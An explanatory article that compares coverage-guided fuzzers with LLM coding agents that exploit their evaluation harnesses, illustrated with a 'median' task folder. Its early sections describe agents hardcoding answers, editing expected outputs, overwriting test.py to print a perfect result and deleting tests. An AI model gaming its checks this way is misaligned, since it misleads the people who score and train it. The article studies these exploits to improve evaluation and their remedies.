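# LLM agents that exploit their test environments, compared with automated fuzzers

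## Fuzzers, LLM agents and evaluation harnesses: what is being compared

A fuzzer is a program that tests software by running it on a very large number of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. An LLM agent is a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, connected to tools such as a command line so that it can work through a task in many steps. Both uncover behaviour that nobody intended. A fuzzer finds inputs that make a program crash, and an agent that has to pass a test sometimes finds a way to pass without doing the work, for example by rewriting the test.

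AI developers compare models by their scores on such tests and also reward models for passing tests in training, so an agent that passes by exploiting the test environment distorts both the comparison and the training. Researchers have studied fuzzing since the 1990s and know a good deal about how what a fuzzer finds depends on its inputs, its feedback and the number of attempts. How much of this applies to agents depends on how they find their exploits, which researchers can't determine from a score.

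### Fuzzers

A small programming task might ask for a Python function, `median`, that returns the middle value of a list of numbers, or the average of the two middle values when the list has an even length. A careless first attempt sorts the list and returns the element at the halfway position. This correctly returns 2 for [1, 2, 3], but it returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4], where the answer should be 2.5. With an empty list, the program stops with an error because there is no element to return.

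Miller and colleagues coined the word "fuzz" in 1990 for a program that sent streams of random characters to other programs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han et al., 2018) defines fuzzing more broadly, as running a program on inputs from a space that extends beyond what the program expects. Its general algorithm is a loop. The fuzzer picks a starting point, often a stored input called a seed, and generates new inputs from it. It runs the program on each one, and a component called the bug oracle determines whether the run broke a rule. The fuzzer then updates its stored material and repeats the process. Many fuzzers also use coverage, the share of the program's code, branches or paths executed so far, to decide which inputs to keep.

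A fuzzer produces raw bytes, but `median` expects a list, so someone has to write a fuzz driver, a small program that turns the bytes into arguments of the right type and calls the function. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) adds that the driver must handle errors and release memory correctly, because its own bugs can otherwise cause failures. Once the driver works, the fuzzer soon produces an empty input, which the driver turns into an empty list. `median` stops with an error, and the fuzzer saves the input. Two fuzzing runs on the same program can differ. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, traces this randomness to the mutations, the scheduling and the computer's environment.

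A fuzzer that detects only crashes will miss the wrong answer for [1, 2, 3, 4], because the `median` function returns 3 without crashing. Catching the error takes a stronger oracle. One option in *SoK* is differential testing, which compares the outputs of programs that should agree. A second, reliable `median` would return 2.5, and the mismatch would reveal the error.

### Agents and their evaluation harnesses

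A language model on its own only produces text. The software that makes it an agent passes the model's commands to tools and returns the results, which the model reads before writing its next command. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this software the agent harness, or scaffold. An evaluation harness gives the agent its task, runs its actions and computes its score. A run is one agent's work on one task, from start to submission, and researchers call it a rollout when it happens in training.

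An agent now gets the `median` task in a folder laid out like those in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark built to make cheating easy. `problem.md` contains the task description, and `solution.py` is the file to complete. `test_cases.json` lists inputs with their expected outputs, and `test.py` runs the solution on those cases and prints the result. The agent can view, edit and run every file. In this simplified example, the harness takes its score from whatever `test.py` prints at the end.

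The agent can earn full marks by writing a correct function. It can also write a `solution.py` that looks up each listed input and returns the listed answer, which is called hardcoding. It can edit `test_cases.json` so that the expected answer for [1, 2, 3, 4] is 3. Or it can replace `test.py` with one line that prints a perfect result.

### Oracles, flaws and exploits

An oracle is whatever decides that a result counts, such as a crash detector for a fuzzer, or a scorer or test suite for an agent. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) treats an oracle as a function $D$ that accepts or rejects a record $a$ of what a tester did to a system and how the system responded. It compares $D$ with an imaginary "ground truth" oracle $G$ that always gives the right answer. $D$ is sound if it accepts only records that $G$ accepts, $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$, and complete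 if it accepts all of them, $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$. In general, a real oracle cannot be both sound and complete.

A flaw is a property of the evaluation harness that allows a pass without the intended work, whether or not anyone exploits it. In the notation of Barr and colleagues, it is a failure of soundness, meaning that $D$ accepts some $a$ that $G$ rejects. To cover the example, $a$ must include everything the agent does in the folder, edits to `test.py` as well as code in `solution.py`. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the flaws of agent benchmarks into eight classes, including three found in the example folder: an agent and a scorer that share one environment, answers stored where the agent can read them, and a scorer that relies on output the agent can influence.

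Tests can also reject correct answers. Some problems in *EvilGenie* have several valid answers, but the test file accepts only one. This failure of completeness is a defect but not a flaw in the sense used here, because it doesn't grant undeserved passes. It can still matter a great deal, since it may leave an agent with no honest way to pass.

In a harness exploit, an agent uses a flaw in the evaluation harness to raise its score. This is one kind of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured objective while defeating its purpose. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) places rewriting tests at the "environment level" and separates it from milder cases, such as a model writing longer or more flattering answers because they score better. A narrower term, tampering, comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) and means changing what the evaluation measures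 instead of improving the solution. Editing `test.py` is tampering, but hardcoding the answers is a harness exploit without tampering because it leaves the tests unchanged.

None of these definitions requires a motive. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, defines cheating by the gap between what a task should measure and how its designers implemented it. NIST's background to the article states that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. Some cases are still hard to classify. If an agent edits `test.py` and also submits a correct function, the edit may have gained it nothing. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, counts any such edit as reward hacking because she defines reward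 hacking by the act. Gabor and colleagues make an exception for agents that delete the test files after passing, which they attribute to training in tidying up.

### Discovering a flaw and using it

A fuzzer's job is only to find failures. It saves the empty list that stopped `median`, and a person decides what to do about it. For a harness exploit, something has to discover that the test file can be edited and that the score depends on it, and then the agent has to make the edit.

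An agent can find a flaw without exploiting it. Gomez points out that an agent that can detect and exploit a defect could use the same capability to report it. Auditors also separate the two steps. BenchJack, Wang and colleagues' auditing system, first lists a benchmark's flaws and then tries to build a working exploit, because some flaws are harmless until combined with others. Unneeded internet access, for instance, matters only if there is something useful online. *BenchShield* (2026) makes a similar distinction for individual runs, using static checks to find properties that would enable an exploit and run records to establish whether an attempt affected the score.

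A model may also discover an exploit long before using it. If it earned reward during training by editing test files, it can edit one in a new folder months later without learning anything about that folder.

A deeper difference between fuzzers and agents is what they attack. A fuzzer sends its inputs to the target, and its basic loop has no step that checks the oracle's verdict. If the driver for `median` passes it a word instead of numbers, the function fails and the fuzzer records a finding, even though the error is in the driver. Someone then has to separate real bugs from false ones. *FuzzAgent* (2026), which describes a system of agents that automates fuzzing for software libraries, treats this validation as essential. The coding agent has the target and the oracle in the same folder, and it can edit `test.py` with the same command it uses to edit `solution.py`. It can therefore exploit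 the harness by attacking the oracle directly.

An agent's edit to a test file does not prove that the agent planned it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a program, evolved by blind variation and selection, that deleted the files of correct answers used to score it. Blind search, too, can tamper with an oracle that is within reach, and a fuzzer leaves its oracle alone largely because its inputs cannot reach it.

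### Search, strategy or habit

If a log shows that an agent replaced `test.py` with a line that prints a perfect result, at least three explanations fit. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation and safety, warns against inferring the mechanism of a failure from its symptoms, and that warning applies here.

The explanation closest to fuzzing is that the agent may have found the exploit by broad search, trying many varied candidates and keeping those that got better feedback, with no model of why they worked. It would have changed the solution a dozen times and the test file a few times, then kept the edit after which the failures stopped.

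The edit may instead have been a goal-directed strategy. An agent following such a strategy chooses an action for its predicted effect on an outcome, so its choice changes if the prediction or the outcome changes. In this case, the agent read `test.py`, traced the score to the printed line, and rewrote that line. It would have left the file alone if it had learned that the harness scores with a private copy. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a related pattern, in which a model pursues what its grader rewards instead of what its designers intended.

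The remaining possible explanation is a learned habit. Training reinforced an exploit, and the model now repeats it in similar situations without searching or planning again. On this explanation, the model edits the tests because the folder resembles ones in which editing the tests was rewarded. It would do so even if the grader ran a private copy of the tests and the edit had no effect.

The contrast between goals and habits comes from psychology. Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, describe the standard test for telling them apart. After training, the experimenter changes the value of an outcome and observes whether the behaviour that produced it also changes. The outcome is withheld during the test so that the subject cannot learn a new response. If the behaviour adjusts, it was goal-directed, and if it persists, psychologists conclude that it was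 habitual. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, caution that too weak a change in value makes goal-directed actions look like habits. An agent that keeps editing `test.py` after a notice that the file no longer counts might be acting from habit, or the notice might not have changed its prediction. Applied to a model, both terms describe how behaviour responds to a change, without implying that the model wants anything.

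The explanations can also be true of the same exploit at different times, because search can happen in three places. The most visible search happens within a run, when the agent tries an edit, reads the output and tries again. This doesn't require changing the model. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which feedback loops induced reward hacking without any update to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

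Search can also happen across many runs. Model outputs vary, so if a laboratory runs the same task a thousand times, one run may happen to make the edit on its first attempt. That run's log looks purposeful, and a reader would need the other 999 logs to see how many attempts were made overall.

An LLM agent's search for exploits can also happen during training. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as repeated trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. Training makes the actions in rewarded rollouts more likely, including any exploits. The trained model may then produce an exploit at once, with no trial and error in the log. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* cites evidence that reinforcement learning can also draw out exploits from what a model already knows about testing environments.

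### Why the cause matters

As Wang and colleagues note, a perfect score mixes real solutions with exploits, and a reader has no principled way to separate them. How widely this distorts scores depends on why agents exploit the harness. If exploits come from broad search, they should become more common as the number of attempts grows, and two laboratories that allow different numbers of attempts could report different scores for the same model. If they come from habits learned in training, they should appear mainly on tasks that resemble the training tasks. If the agent is goal-directed, it could exploit a harness unlike any in its training, which would put scores on new benchmarks in doubt too. In every case, comparisons between models become less reliable, because loopholes put a model that keeps to the intent of the task at a disadvantage.

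A model's habits can distort its score even when the model isn't cheating. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case reported by an engineer at Anthropic. A newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows returned, to its database queries. These clauses happened to avoid a bug in the harness, and much of the model's apparent improvement disappeared after the engineer fixed the bug.

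The remedy for a well-known flaw hardly depends on its cause. Dharna and colleagues distinguish systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their environment. In the `median` folder, the remedy for hardcoding is to hide the tests from the agent, and the remedy for editing `test.py` is to lock the file. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which studies how to suppress reward hacking by changing a model's internal representations, acknowledges that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler.

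Unknown flaws are harder to handle, and the right response depends largely on why they get exploited. If the cause is broad search, an auditor can run a similar search first and repair the flaws it finds. If the agent is pursuing a goal, each repair may only move the exploit to the next flaw, so the developer also has to change what the agent does when it finds one, perhaps by giving it a way to report the defect. A reporting channel does little if the cause is habit, because an agent that edits test files by rote may never have noticed a defect to report. Locking `test.py` would stop the edit in this folder, but the habit would remain in folders without a lock, and removing the habit would probably take further training.

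## How a fuzzer finds unintended behaviour

A fuzzer that sends random inputs to `median` will soon produce the empty list, but most bugs in larger programs lie behind checks that nearly all random inputs fail. An image viewer, for example, rejects a file whose opening bytes are wrong, so the code that decodes the picture never runs. *Registered Report* (Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues) describes a further weakness of purely random testing. When a random input passes a check, the fuzzer has no record of the success unless a crash follows at once, so it cannot build on that input.

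AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, keeps such a record. *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli, 2025) calls AFL and its successor AFL++ the most widely used fuzzers.

### The loop of a coverage-guided fuzzer

AFL starts from a few seeds, usually valid inputs supplied by a person, and keeps them in a queue with any useful inputs it generates later. To choose the next seed, it marks a small set of queued inputs that together execute all the code covered so far, preferring short and fast ones, and skips most of the rest. It then decides how many altered copies of the seed to make, a number fuzzing researchers call the seed's energy. In AFL++, this ranges from 16 to many thousands. AFL assigns more energy to a seed that runs quickly, covers a lot of code or results from a long chain of earlier finds.

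AFL then mutates the seed, first working through it in order by flipping bits, adding and subtracting numbers up to 35, and writing in values that often cause trouble, such as 0 or the largest possible integer. After that, it makes several random changes at once, at random positions. AFL++ has 32 operations for this random stage, from flipping one bit to deleting a block of bytes, and each has a fixed probability regardless of the program being tested. Kitsios and colleagues built a fuzzer, MuoFuzz, that learns which operations tend to succeed after which others. It reached higher coverage than AFL++ and another competing fuzzer on 10 of 13 programs. However, MuoFuzz stores only success rates and has no model of why one operation should work well after another.

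The fuzzer then runs the program on each copy. A special compiler has inserted code that reports which parts of the program execute. AFL records jumps between basic blocks, which are stretches of code without a branch, and counts how often each jump occurs. It groups the counts into coarse ranges, so it treats a loop that repeats 41 times the same as one that repeats 40 times. An input that produces a new jump, or moves a count into a new range, joins the queue. AFL discards the rest, except for inputs that crash the program, which it saves for a person to examine.

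AFL keeps an input for doing something different, whether or not it did something better. Fioraldi and colleagues call this rule novelty search. In their preliminary experiments, replacing it with a fitness score brought no benefit. A jump is new only once, so a fuzzer gains no coverage by repeating an input. An evaluation harness, however, gives an agent the same score each time it uses the same exploit, so training on that score can favour repetition.

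### What a fuzzer can observe

Researchers classify fuzzers by how much information they use about the program's inner workings. A black-box fuzzer, like those of the early 1990s, only runs the program and watches the result. A white-box fuzzer analyses the code. It collects the conditions that an input met at each branch, changes one of them, and passes the set to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying those conditions. The solver returns an input that should take the other branch. A grey-box fuzzer, such as AFL, receives a little information from inside the program, in AFL's case coverage, but does not analyse the code.

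*Learning Inputs in Greybox Fuzzing* (Wüstholz and Christakis, 2018) describes a trade-off between white-box and black-box fuzzers. White-box fuzzers are very good at reaching new paths but spend much of their time on analysis, while black-box fuzzers are fast but mostly exercise shallow code. A coding agent doesn't face quite the same choice. In the `median` folder, it can read `test.py` as a white-box tool would, and it can also run the file and look only at the output.

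A fuzzer needs an oracle to recognise a failure, and crashes are not enough because some failures don't cause one. A C program can write past the end of a block of memory and keep running, and the damage may appear much later or never. Sanitizers address this by adding checks to the program during compilation. AddressSanitizer, the best known, stops the program at an invalid memory access, and others catch errors such as integer overflow.

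In *Nyx-Net* (Schumilo, Aschermann and colleagues, 2021), the fuzzer found a memory error in dcmtk, a toolkit for medical images, within ten seconds when AddressSanitizer was on. Without it, the same fuzzer found the bug in only some attempts, depending on how the program's memory happened to be arranged at the start. However, sanitizers catch only the kinds of error they check for.

### A bug behind a four-byte constant

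Suppose a program reads a file and crashes only if four particular bytes have specific values. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are $256^4 = 2^{32}$ combinations, or about 4.3 billion. A fuzzer that chooses those bytes uniformly at random triggers the crash with probability $2^{-32}$ per input.

Wüstholz and Christakis tested AFL on a similar problem. Their function has five possible paths, one of which runs only if a 32-bit integer equals 42 and two other numbers meet certain conditions. AFL generated about 311 million different inputs in 12 hours and found the other four paths, but not that one. At this speed, about 7,200 inputs a second, random guessing would take about a week on average to hit one value in $2^{32}$, even without the other conditions.

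Coverage doesn't help if the program compares all four bytes in a single step. An input with three correct bytes takes the same branch as an input with none, and AFL discards both. The situation changes if the program checks one byte at a time and moves to a new branch after each match. An input with the first byte right now produces a new jump, so the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it further. Each byte takes about 256 random guesses on average, provided that the mutations land in the right place:

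$$4 \times 256 = 1024 \quad \text{instead of} \quad 2^{32} \approx 4{,}300{,}000{,}000.$$

If the fuzzer also picks the position at random, it needs roughly as many times more attempts as the input has bytes. A 1,000-byte file would take about a million mutations, which is still about 4,000 times fewer than blind guessing. These figures exclude the effort that a real fuzzer spends on other seeds.

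A more informative signal further reduces the number of inputs needed. Wüstholz and Christakis's fuzzer measures how far each input was from taking a branch. One of their examples subtracts 7 from the input $x$ and checks whether the result is 42, so the distance is $|(x-7)-42|$. An input of 10 gives a distance of 39, and an input of 20 gives 29. A straight line through these two points reaches zero at 49, which is the input that passes the check. Using such distances, their fuzzer took 0.27 seconds and 372 inputs to cover all five paths of the function that AFL had failed to cover fully.

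An LLM agent that can read the source code needs one attempt, because it can find the constant in the comparison and write a file that contains it. A white-box fuzzer can do the same with a constraint solver. Even AFL can succeed quickly if a user gives it a dictionary, a list of byte sequences to insert. Fioraldi and colleagues mention one such sequence, the four-byte constant at the start of Linux executable files.

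The methods need different numbers of attempts mainly because they get their information from different sources. Singling out one value among $2^{32}$ takes 32 bits of information. A failed guess gives a blind fuzzer almost no information. Coverage supplies eight bits with each matched byte, and the source code or the dictionary contains all 32 before the first attempt. A low number of attempts is therefore weak evidence of good reasoning, because the answer may already have been available.

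The same caution applies to an agent that rewrites `test.py` correctly on its first try, because it may have learned the edit in training, much as a user can give AFL a dictionary. A record of which files the agent opened would be more informative than the number of attempts.

Even without a signal to guide it, a fuzzer can find a bug if the search space is small enough. Antithesis, a company that sells automated software testing, describes a bug in a text converter that affected exactly one of the 1,114,112 possible Unicode characters. No input came closer to the bug than any other, so a guided search had nothing to follow, but a computer could try every character in about a second. Similarly, if an agent can edit only a few files in a harness, it may find the vulnerable one by trial and error.

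### Fuzzers that pursue a target

A coverage-guided fuzzer searches for new code anywhere in the program, but developers often want to reach one place, such as a recently changed line. Directed grey-box fuzzing guides inputs towards a chosen location by measuring how close each one comes to it. *FGo* (Lau, 2023) describes the method of AFLGo, the first directed grey-box fuzzer.

Before fuzzing begins, AFLGo computes how many calls separate each function from the target functions, and derives from this a distance $d(b)$ for each basic block $b$. A block at the target has distance zero. If there are several targets, AFLGo takes the harmonic mean, which leans towards the nearest one: distances of 1 and 3 give 1.5, where the ordinary average would be 2. The distance of an input $s$ is the ordinary average over the set $P(s)$ of blocks that it executes, leaving out blocks from which the program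 cannot reach the target:

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{|P(s)|} \sum_{b \in P(s)} d(b).$$

AFLGo rescales this number to lie between 0 and 1 and treats it as a loss to minimise. It gives more energy to inputs with a small distance. The schedule is based on simulated annealing, an optimisation method that explores widely at first and later concentrates on the best candidates. The mutations are as random as before, and the distance affects only how many copies of each seed the fuzzer makes.

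Lau tried to speed this up by stopping many executions once they could no longer reach the target. On four known crashes in a library called LibMing, the new fuzzer was 4.6 times as fast as AFLGo on one and 1.4 times as fast on another, but about five times slower on a third. Neither fuzzer reproduced the fourth within six hours. Lau reports an average improvement of 106%, which obscures this variation.

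Distance through the code is of little use when progress depends on data. *AIJon* (Vadayath, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a maze program that has one branch for each direction of movement. A fuzzer executes all four branches almost immediately. After that, a player at the start and a player one step from the goal produce the same coverage. IJON, an extension of AFL, lets a person add a line of code that reports the player's coordinates, so every new position counts as new coverage. Its repository, RUB-SysSec's *IJON Space Explorer*, lists similar functions, including one that favours inputs that raise a chosen value.

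The best-known demonstration uses the video game Super Mario Bros., where the fuzzer's inputs are sequences of button presses. *Ijon* (2020) reports that an annotation, usually a single line, is enough for a fuzzer to play and solve the game's levels. The annotation specifies which of the game's internal values to track, and the fuzzer generates the button presses by random mutation.

A language model can also write the hints. Vadayath and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the game's code and asked it to write the annotations, which drew on the model's understanding of the game. The fuzzer, which has no such understanding, solved 18 of 28 levels in eight-hour trials, whether a person or the model had written the hints. Solving times were about equal overall, but on individual levels the fuzzer ranged from three times faster to four times slower with the model's hints.

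Schumilo and colleagues repeated the Mario experiment with a fuzzer that can save the state of the whole machine in the middle of a level, so it could retry a difficult jump without replaying everything before it. In its most aggressive setting, it was 11 times faster than IJON on average. It also regularly completed level 2-1 with a wall jump, a glitch that lets Mario jump off the side of a wall. IJON's developers had thought this level might be impossible.

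Antithesis reports that its own system finished the whole game in about 45 minutes on a workstation processor from around 2018. The system's only hints were the memory addresses of Mario's horizontal and vertical positions and the current level. It occasionally passed through solid walls by exploiting errors in the game's collision checks. It also reached the Minus World, a level that exists only because of a glitch.

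For the space shooter Gradius, Antithesis first gave the system detailed information about weapons, upgrades and the ship's position. The engineers later removed nearly all of it, leaving an instruction to maximise the time since the console was switched on, with conditions on three bytes of memory that record whether a single-player game is in progress, whether the game is paused and whether the death animation is playing. The system still beat the game. It spent most of its upgrades on speed, clipped through walls, and survived one boss by staying in a corner, out of reach of bullets, until the boss left.

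The system generated random sequences of button presses, saved states in which the ship was still alive, and continued from those. It had no representation of a boss, a bullet or a corner. The final recording leaves out all the attempts in which the ship was somewhere else and died, so someone watching only that recording could easily think the ship's position in the corner was planned.

In these games, people chose the target, and the fuzzer reached it by selecting among random attempts. This process involved no beliefs, plans or predictions of what a button press would do. Behaviour that looks purposeful, even a glitch that looks ingenious, therefore does not by itself show a goal-directed strategy.

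Some fuzzers make predictions, so the distinction between search and strategy isn't the same as the one between fuzzers and agents. The fuzzer of Wüstholz and Christakis proposes 49 because it estimates that 49 will bring the cost to zero. This estimate is a very small model of the program, limited to one number and one branch.

Böttinger, Godefroid and Singh (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing*, go further and describe fuzzing as a Markov decision process. This is the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which a decision-maker observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Here the state is a stretch of the input and the action is a rule for rewriting it. The reward can be the number of basic blocks that the program executes for the first time. The fuzzer tries to maximise

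$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_{t+1},$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is the reward after step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A neural network estimates the total future reward of each action. The fuzzer usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. In a preliminary test on a program that extracts text from PDF files, it did better than random mutation.

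Böttinger and colleagues add that, after enough training, the fuzzer can stop learning and generate inputs from the fixed network. It then repeats whatever training reinforced, and changing the reward would no longer affect its choices.

### Coverage as a proxy

A coverage-guided fuzzer uses coverage to decide which inputs to keep for mutation, and a separate crash detector to decide which ones to report as bugs. An input that raises coverage but never leads to a crash therefore wastes time but doesn't produce a false bug report. For an agent in training, the same score often both guides learning and determines what counts as success.

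The careless version of `median` shows why executing a line may not expose its bug. Given the list [1, 2, 3], the function executes every line and returns the correct answer, so line coverage is complete after one input even though both bugs remain. Given [1, 2, 3, 4], it executes the same lines but returns the wrong number. Given an empty list, it stops at a line that worked for the earlier inputs. Each bug depends on the input data, which line coverage does not record.

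Vadayath and colleagues measured the gap between reaching faulty code and triggering the bug in it, using Magma, a collection of 138 known bugs in nine real software projects. Magma records when an input reaches the faulty code and, separately, when it meets the conditions that trigger the bug. Over repeated 24-hour sessions, the fuzzer AFL++ reached 72 of the bugs but triggered only 38. For one bug in the image library LibTIFF, a fuzzer with hand-written hints reached the faulty code about 4 million times before it triggered the bug.

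One response is to give the fuzzer more detailed feedback about the program's state, meaning the current values of its variables. *SandPuppy*, by Paliath, Trickel and colleagues, cites earlier work in which human-assisted fuzzers found more vulnerabilities than automated ones while executing strictly less code. Their tool monitors how variables change during an initial fuzzing session, picks those that seem to represent the program's state, and adds them to the feedback. It generally achieved higher coverage than other fuzzers and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in two programs.

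Vadayath and colleagues had less success with IJON-style hints on Magma, even though they placed the hints directly around the known bugs, which should have made the task easier. With hints from a language model, the fuzzer triggered 34 bugs, compared with 38 for plain AFL++. It was faster on 16 bugs and slower on 18. The quality of the model's hints doesn't seem to be the main reason for the weak result, since the fuzzer triggered only 37 bugs with hints the researchers wrote, with a similar mix of gains and losses.

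They attribute this to hints redirecting the fuzzer's limited effort. On one bug in the library LibXML2, plain AFL++ reached the faulty code almost 7 million times and triggered the bug. The fuzzer with hand-written hints reached it about 400,000 times and missed the bug, because it had spent its effort on another bug nearby. In the LibTIFF case, the fuzzer kept returning to the same code after triggering the bug, and had reached that code almost 64 million times by the end of the day.

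Mario's horizontal position is an unusually good guide because moving right is nearly the same as making progress. Few variables in ordinary software are so simply related to a bug. The success of the game experiments therefore depends a good deal on the choice of hint, and is weaker evidence of how the same search would perform with a worse one.

Coverage is still useful for comparing fuzzers, because many tests find no bugs. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran 10 fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 sessions of 23 hours for each combination. The fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports, which the researchers reduced to 235 distinct bugs. As a fuzzer covered more code, it also found more bugs, and the correlation was very strong.

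Coverage and bug counts agreed less on which fuzzer was best. When Böhme and colleagues ranked the fuzzers on each program, once by coverage and once by bugs found, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Coverage and bugs both accumulate as a fuzzer explores a program, so they correlate strongly, but a fuzzer with slightly more coverage than a rival may not find more bugs.

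Part of the disagreement may come from the bug counts, because bugs are rare and luck has a large effect on how many a fuzzer finds. Madadi, Lee and colleagues tested this in *In Bugs We Trust?* (2026) by splitting a benchmark's programs into random halves and comparing the rankings of fuzzers on each half. Rankings by coverage agreed strongly, while rankings by bugs agreed only weakly on Google's FuzzBench and moderately on Magma. On FuzzBench, coverage on one half predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bug counts did. On Magma, coverage and bug counts predicted it about equally well.

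These results support using coverage to rank fuzzers, which is easier than predicting whether a particular input will expose a particular bug. Coverage is also harder to measure correctly than it seems. *The Things That Count* (2026) examined how FuzzBench collects and analyses coverage and found problems at every stage.

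## How discoveries grow with the number of attempts

A fuzzer makes most of its discoveries early. In one session on libjpeg-turbo, a library that decodes images, AFL found 4,944 paths through the program in the first 12 hours and only about 150 more in the next 12. The person running the fuzzer has to decide whether to continue, but can't tell how many paths remain from the number found so far. A developer who has watched an agent exploit an evaluation harness in several different ways faces the same problem, because further runs might show new exploits or only repeat the old ones.

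### Software testing as species discovery

*STADS* ("Software Testing as Discovery of Species"; Böhme, 2018) applies a method from ecology to software testing, using the libjpeg-turbo session as an example. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest soon catches the common species and misses many rare ones, but can use how often each species turned up to estimate how many were missed. In Böhme's model, each input is one captured insect and each kind of behaviour is a species. A species can be a path, a crash or anything else a tester can recognise in an execution.

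Each species has its own chance of appearing. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, give the expected number of species after $n$ attempts as

$$\mathbb{E}[S(n)] = \sum_{i=1}^{S} \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right],$$

where $S(n)$ is the number of species found after $n$ attempts, $S$ is the total number that exist, and $p_i$ is the probability that a single attempt shows species $i$. The term $(1-p_i)^n$ is the chance that all $n$ attempts miss species $i$. If a species appears once in 1,000 attempts on average, a fuzzer has a 10% chance of finding it within 100 attempts, 63% within 1,000 and almost 100% within 10,000.

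### Estimating what remains

Testers don't know the probabilities $p_i$, but the rare species they have already found contain information about the ones they haven't. The Good-Turing estimate of the discovery probability, the chance that the next attempt shows something not seen before, is

$$\hat{U}(n) = \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $f_1$ is the number of species seen exactly once in $n$ attempts. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) obtains this formula by leaving out one attempt at a time. If the omitted attempt showed a species that no other attempt showed, it would have been a discovery after the other $n-1$. This is true of exactly $f_1$ of the $n$ attempts, so the average is $f_1/n$.

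After 12 hours on libjpeg-turbo, AFL had generated 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared only once. The probability that the next input would reach a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, or one new path for every 142,000 inputs. After 24 hours, with 95 such paths in 124.8 million inputs, the probability had fallen to one in 1.3 million. AFL's display made progress look faster at 24 hours, when the latest new path was 31 seconds old, than at 12 hours, when it was 18 minutes old. This was misleading because the time since the last discovery depends heavily on luck.

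The session produced no crashes. If the tester counts each new crash as a species, the discovery probability is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a new crash. This limit applies only to inputs this fuzzer can generate from its seeds and errors its oracle detects.

A second estimate, Chao1, concerns the total number of species:

$$\hat{S} = S(n) + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2},$$

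where $f_2$ is the number of species seen exactly twice. The full formula multiplies the fraction by $(n-1)/n$, which makes almost no difference when $n$ is large. If many species have appeared once and few have appeared twice, the fuzzer is still meeting most of its rare species for the first time, and the estimate of what remains is high.

At 12 hours, 70 paths had appeared exactly twice, which gives an estimated total of $4{,}944 + 447^2/140 \approx 6{,}371$. This was probably too high, because by the end of a week AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimate was 5,408. The 24-hour estimate put the share of paths found at 98%, which implies a total of about 5,200. This was certainly too low, because AFL went on to find more paths than that. Chao's estimator, which *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes as a lower bound, is a lower bound only on average, so the estimate from a single session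 can be above or below the true total.

Such estimates are hard to check because nobody knows how many paths or branches of a large program a fuzzer can reach. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test using programs built so that the reachable code is known. The researchers plan to generate 100 such programs of about 100,000 lines each and fuzz each one 100 times. They will then check whether the true number falls within the 90% confidence intervals of 12 estimators, including relatives of Chao1.

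They also plan to test the estimators on 32 real programs by changing the unit of counting. Researchers often group a fuzzer's inputs into intervals, such as 15 minutes, and count the intervals in which each piece of code appeared. If 60-minute intervals give a very different total, the estimator is unreliable. The paper is a study plan and reports no results, but it cites earlier work on a related problem in which estimates changed with the unit. It also cites evidence for a simpler rule, which is to stop once at least as many species have appeared exactly twice as exactly once. The libjpeg-turbo session had not reached that point after a day.

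### The cost of the next bug

Böhme and Falk studied how discoveries grow with computing power, using almost 300 open-source programs, the fuzzers AFL and LibFuzzer, and over four years of processor time. They found that with twice the machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time, so 512 machines would reduce a search of 5 hours and 40 minutes to under a minute. But in a fixed time, each doubling of the machines adds only about the same number of new bugs as the doubling before. If one more bug takes twice as many machines, ten more take about 1,000 times as many.

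Böhme and Falk simulated multiple machines by dividing the times recorded in real sessions by the number of machines, which assumes that the machines share all their finds without any overhead. The result for known bugs follows directly from this assumption, but the exponential growth in the number of machines needed to find new bugs also depends on how quickly discoveries slowed down in the recorded sessions. The slowdown was even worse for some programs. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines achieved no more coverage in 45 minutes than eight did.

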